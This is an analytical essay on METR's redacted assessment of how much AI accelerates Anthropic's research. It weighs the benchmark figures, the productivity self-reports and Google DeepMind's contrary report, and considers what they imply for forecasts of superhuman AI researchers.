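The most important input to timeline models is how much AI already speeds up AI research, and only a few companies have the data to estimate it. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt by outsiders so far to estimate it. Because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence, readers have to decide how far to trust METR on points that almost nobody else can check.

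### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, for about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The records covered unreleased models and included forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

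Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't explore Anthropic's internal systems freely. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR didn't ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

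The visit let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Someone who had seen only this version could reasonably have guessed a factor of 1.3. The private version of the same document, described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

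The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

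### What METR measured and what it judged

METR's report contains both calculations from benchmark scores and conclusions that its staff reached by weighing everything they had seen.

| Question | METR's answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster has Anthropic's capability index grown since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark scores |
| What if the analysis makes other reasonable choices? | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Benchmark scores |
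| What if it includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times | Benchmark scores |
| How much faster is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks? | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising | Judgement, partly from redacted evidence |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | Judgement, partly from redacted evidence |

The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. A growth rate of 1.9 means the company made almost two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. The 95% interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty because it allows only for noise in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and changing that assumption produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure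 of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Much of the measured acceleration depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change more likely and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But if Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, the comparison exaggerates how fast it is moving now.

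Most of the METR team endorsed "about twice as fast". The team was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

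AP (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out METR's qualification about well-specified tasks. These tasks have clear instructions and gradable results, so they don't include deciding what research to pursue.

### What can a reader infer from a redaction?

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted except where noted. In November, METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. If companies could forbid such statements, readers couldn't tell these two cases apart.

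Anthropic controlled what METR could publish but not what METR concluded, so the usual suspicion that a company hides evidence because it is embarrassing applies only partly here. If the hidden data had been strong evidence against acceleration, METR could still have written that there probably wasn't any. Anthropic could influence the conclusion more by refusing requests for evidence, since METR couldn't weigh what it never saw.

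METR says the evidence it couldn't describe includes intermediate measurements from model training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Comparing METR's conclusions with its published figures gives a rough idea of how this evidence affected them. METR's overall estimate is about the same as the published figure of 1.9, so the hidden evidence doesn't seem to have changed it much. It may have made METR more willing to dismiss the lowest results, such as 1.1. The hidden evidence matters most for the 80% figure, because the published benchmark scores don't separate AI's contribution from other causes.

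Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That's a natural reading, but METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So although METR saw a lot more evidence than its readers, the extra evidence may not have been much more one-sided than what it published.

METR has some reasons to be gentle with Anthropic, and acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. But its record is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report didn't support its own conclusion, and it disputed the wording of the August one. Mowshowitz also observes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Their finding of it is more persuasive for that reason.

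Suppose a reader thought there was a 30% chance that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's progress. Suppose she also thought METR had perhaps a 60% chance of reaching the conclusion it did if this was true, and a 15% chance if it wasn't. METR's conclusion should then raise her estimate to 63%. If she thinks ambiguous data and a company full of enthusiasts could easily have misled METR, she might raise the 15% to 30%, and her estimate would then rise only to 46%. Publishing the redacted evidence would mainly help her choose between 63% and 46%.

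### From twice as fast to ten times as productive

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate would mean for individual researchers. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Let m be the old yearly gain from better methods and c the yearly gain from more training compute. To double the total, the gain from methods has to rise from m to 2m + c, which is an increase by a factor of

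2 + c/m

If c is between m/2 and m, the factor is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

rate of finding better methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, a factor of between 4 and 9. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates a factor of about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji votes to report that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds the two figures surprisingly close.

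A tenfold increase, in her sense, would mean that each researcher got ten days' work done in one day. That is more than each would gain from nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. If better models then speed researchers up further, she argues, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, later objected to the assumption about experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing power for training models, not in the computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become much more productive would be crazy not to give them more computing power for experiments. In Cotra's formula, doubling that computing power halves the labour needed, so for better methods to arrive 2.5 times as fast, researchers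 would need to become only about 3 times as productive instead of 6.

Tadepalli also used a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In that model, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That would account for about a quarter of the measured acceleration, more than the 20% that METR left for everything except AI.

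The disagreement is partly about definitions, because AI may be the reason Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments. But it matters a lot for forecasts, because a company can give every researcher a better model almost at once, whereas more computing power requires chips, electricity and money. If much of the acceleration comes from experiments, it will be harder to sustain.

### From the assessment to superhuman researchers in 2027

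Five days after METR published its report, Lifland and colleagues turned it into a forecast. They estimated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This follows from taking 80% of the extra speed in METR's measured figure:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The result is sensitive to both numbers. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.15 times as fast.

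The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* had AI speeding up research by 1.7 times five months later than this. In August the same forecasters had judged that events were running behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project wrote then that its timelines had hardly changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. By November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They used several methods to get there, and Lifland and colleagues published these results:

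| Method | Date for SAR | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own graph |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Index scores, partly with self-reports |
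| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 | Assumes a software-only singularity |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

Most of the evidence behind the six methods comes from one company, Anthropic, so they provide less support than six independent methods would. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be a temporary burst, several of the predicted dates will be too early. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving itself without more computing power. Erdil and others doubt that assumption, so the model gives them no reason to change their minds.

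The February 2027 date comes from an especially fragile calculation. The AI Futures Model produces thousands of possible futures, and the forecasters kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. A speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, so the forecast rests on the model's most unusual futures. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because this removed many of the futures with the most explosive growth.

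### Was the model wrong, or the report?

When an observation is very unlikely under a model, either the model or the observation is wrong. A forecaster who trusted Kokotajlo's model completely would give a speed-up of 1.7 a 4% chance. If METR would report such a speed-up 70% of the time when it was real and 15% of the time when it wasn't, its report should raise her estimate only to 16%, and she should conclude that METR had probably made a mistake.

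Nobody should have trusted the model that much. Suppose instead that she gave it a 70% chance of being roughly right, and gave a speed-up of 1.7 a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Her overall estimate for that speed-up would start at 12%. METR's report should raise it to 38% and lower her confidence in the model from 70% to 56%. The surprise therefore makes both the model and the report look less reliable, without discrediting either. If she thought METR would report such a speed-up by mistake only 5% of the time, her estimate for the speed-up should rise to 65%.

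Other documents suggest that more of the error came from the model. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its published description of Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Its private estimate in August was close to two. People with access to the company's data were therefore much less surprised than outside modellers such as Greenblatt, who had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. But both of Anthropic's estimates could reflect a mistake shared across the company.

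Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion, which is a good reason to be careful with its next forecast. The model was wrong about how much AI was already helping in November 2026, so it may also be wrong about how much more help is needed before companies can do without human researchers. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but they depend on a change observed over about a year continuing for another.

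### Can people judge their own speed?

Several of these calculations use self-reports, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) let experienced programmers use AI on some tasks in their own open-source projects but not on others. The programmers thought AI was making them faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with it.

The slowdown result is out of date, since the trial used AI from early 2025 and METR's later data showed a small speed-up. But there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at noticing how long their work takes. METR (2026) still considers surveys a useful addition to other evidence, because they are cheap and researchers can use them to study questions they can't study any other way. METR thinks the worst flaw of surveys is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

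Anthropic used a survey to argue that one of its models couldn't automate research. METR's May review found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the company's conclusion, but only because other evidence supported it. The Slack polls are used to support a different claim, that AI helps enormously, but a reader who dismisses either source because of its method should be equally strict with the other.

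The available estimates of individual productivity differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Source | What it compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | Time per task with and without AI | 0.84 |
| METR's later data | Time per task with and without AI | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| OpenAI staff survey, as interpreted by Tadepalli | What researchers would give up to keep the best models | About 1.3 |
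| Anthropic's code output, spring 2026 | Lines of code per engineer | 8 |
| Cotra's inference from METR's report | Labour needed to explain the acceleration | About 10 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Staff's impression of their own speed | 12 |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that its figure for lines of code is almost certainly higher than the real gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research and development as a whole to go twice as fast. Cotra's answer to a similar question was about 10, so even people at the same organisation disagree widely about how much researchers' productivity speeds up research overall.

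*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from Redwood Research, offers a better way to ask about productivity gains from AI. If AI makes people four times as fast, a company should be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for staff who do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay expresses doubt that Anthropic's staff had reached that point and questions whether the company itself believed the figure.

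Tadepalli applies a similar test to a sevenfold speed-up. He calculates that a company with that speed-up would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose its best AI models. The figure follows if a team's output grows with the square root of its size, because a team one forty-ninth as large then produces a seventh as much. On the same assumption, the twelvefold speed-up in the Slack polls would justify firing more than 99%. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject such a trade, and that many people who say they are "12 times" as productive wouldn't say they were 1,100% more productive, though the two are equivalent.

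OpenAI asked its researchers about trades like these. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the best models, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. But OpenAI's question compared the best models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the total speed-up from AI must be higher if GPT-5.2 was useful at all. The researchers' answer is still hard to reconcile with a speed-up of 12.

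### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google DeepMind's models compete with Anthropic's, so a large effect of AI on AI research should be visible there too. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

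Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recent recovery as evidence that help from AI isn't yet critical to progress at the leading companies. Its public models had fallen well behind by the spring of 2026 and then largely caught up. If a company's speed depended mainly on having better internal models, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He admits that it may still trail in models that aren't public.

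Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, later gave a different impression. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true. AI might have contributed a lot to the latest models without making progress faster than before, for example if it only made up for ideas getting harder to find. The situation could also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or he may have been speaking loosely in the interview.

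The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it gives figures that can be compared with later ones. But it is also an insider's judgement, and no outside team has published an assessment of Google DeepMind like METR's of Anthropic. The two companies' findings are compatible if Anthropic uses AI better, or if its best internal models are further ahead. If neither is true, one company has probably misread its own data. A reader who raised her estimate because of METR's report should therefore lower it somewhat because of Google DeepMind's, although many November forecasts hardly took Google DeepMind's report into account.

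### What would make the testimony stronger?

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Brinsa reports that he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive. Some improvements wouldn't require the company to reveal such details.

The simplest step would be for Anthropic to publish the growth in its computing power for experiments as a ratio to the earlier trend. This would do much to settle Tadepalli's objection without revealing how the company trains its models. Anthropic could also ask its staff about trades instead of multiples, and publish the exact wording and the full distribution of answers. METR's May review recommended larger samples and finer answer options.

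A trial would be better than any survey. Anthropic could randomly assign some research projects to an older model for a month and measure how much they slowed down. Anthropic would lose some progress, but if AI accounts for most of its acceleration, the effect should be large enough to show up quickly.

Secret forecasts can also be checked later. METR saw Anthropic's predictions for a future model but couldn't publish them. It could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone edits them. When the model is no longer sensitive, Anthropic could release the file, and outsiders could confirm that it was the original and score the predictions. The rest of the redacted evidence could be released on a similar timetable, since AI trade secrets rarely stay valuable for long.

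A second team could examine the same evidence, preferably one that includes someone who has publicly doubted that AI is accelerating research. If the sceptic also estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, METR's figure would be harder to attribute to its staff's outlook. It would help even more if the same team had access to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because the team could then apply one method to all three companies and find out whether they really differ or just measure progress differently.

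Governments can compel companies to hand over evidence they won't share voluntarily. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should see the full report. The public would still have to trust someone else's account of the report, but would no longer depend on a single assessor that needs the company's goodwill to be invited back.
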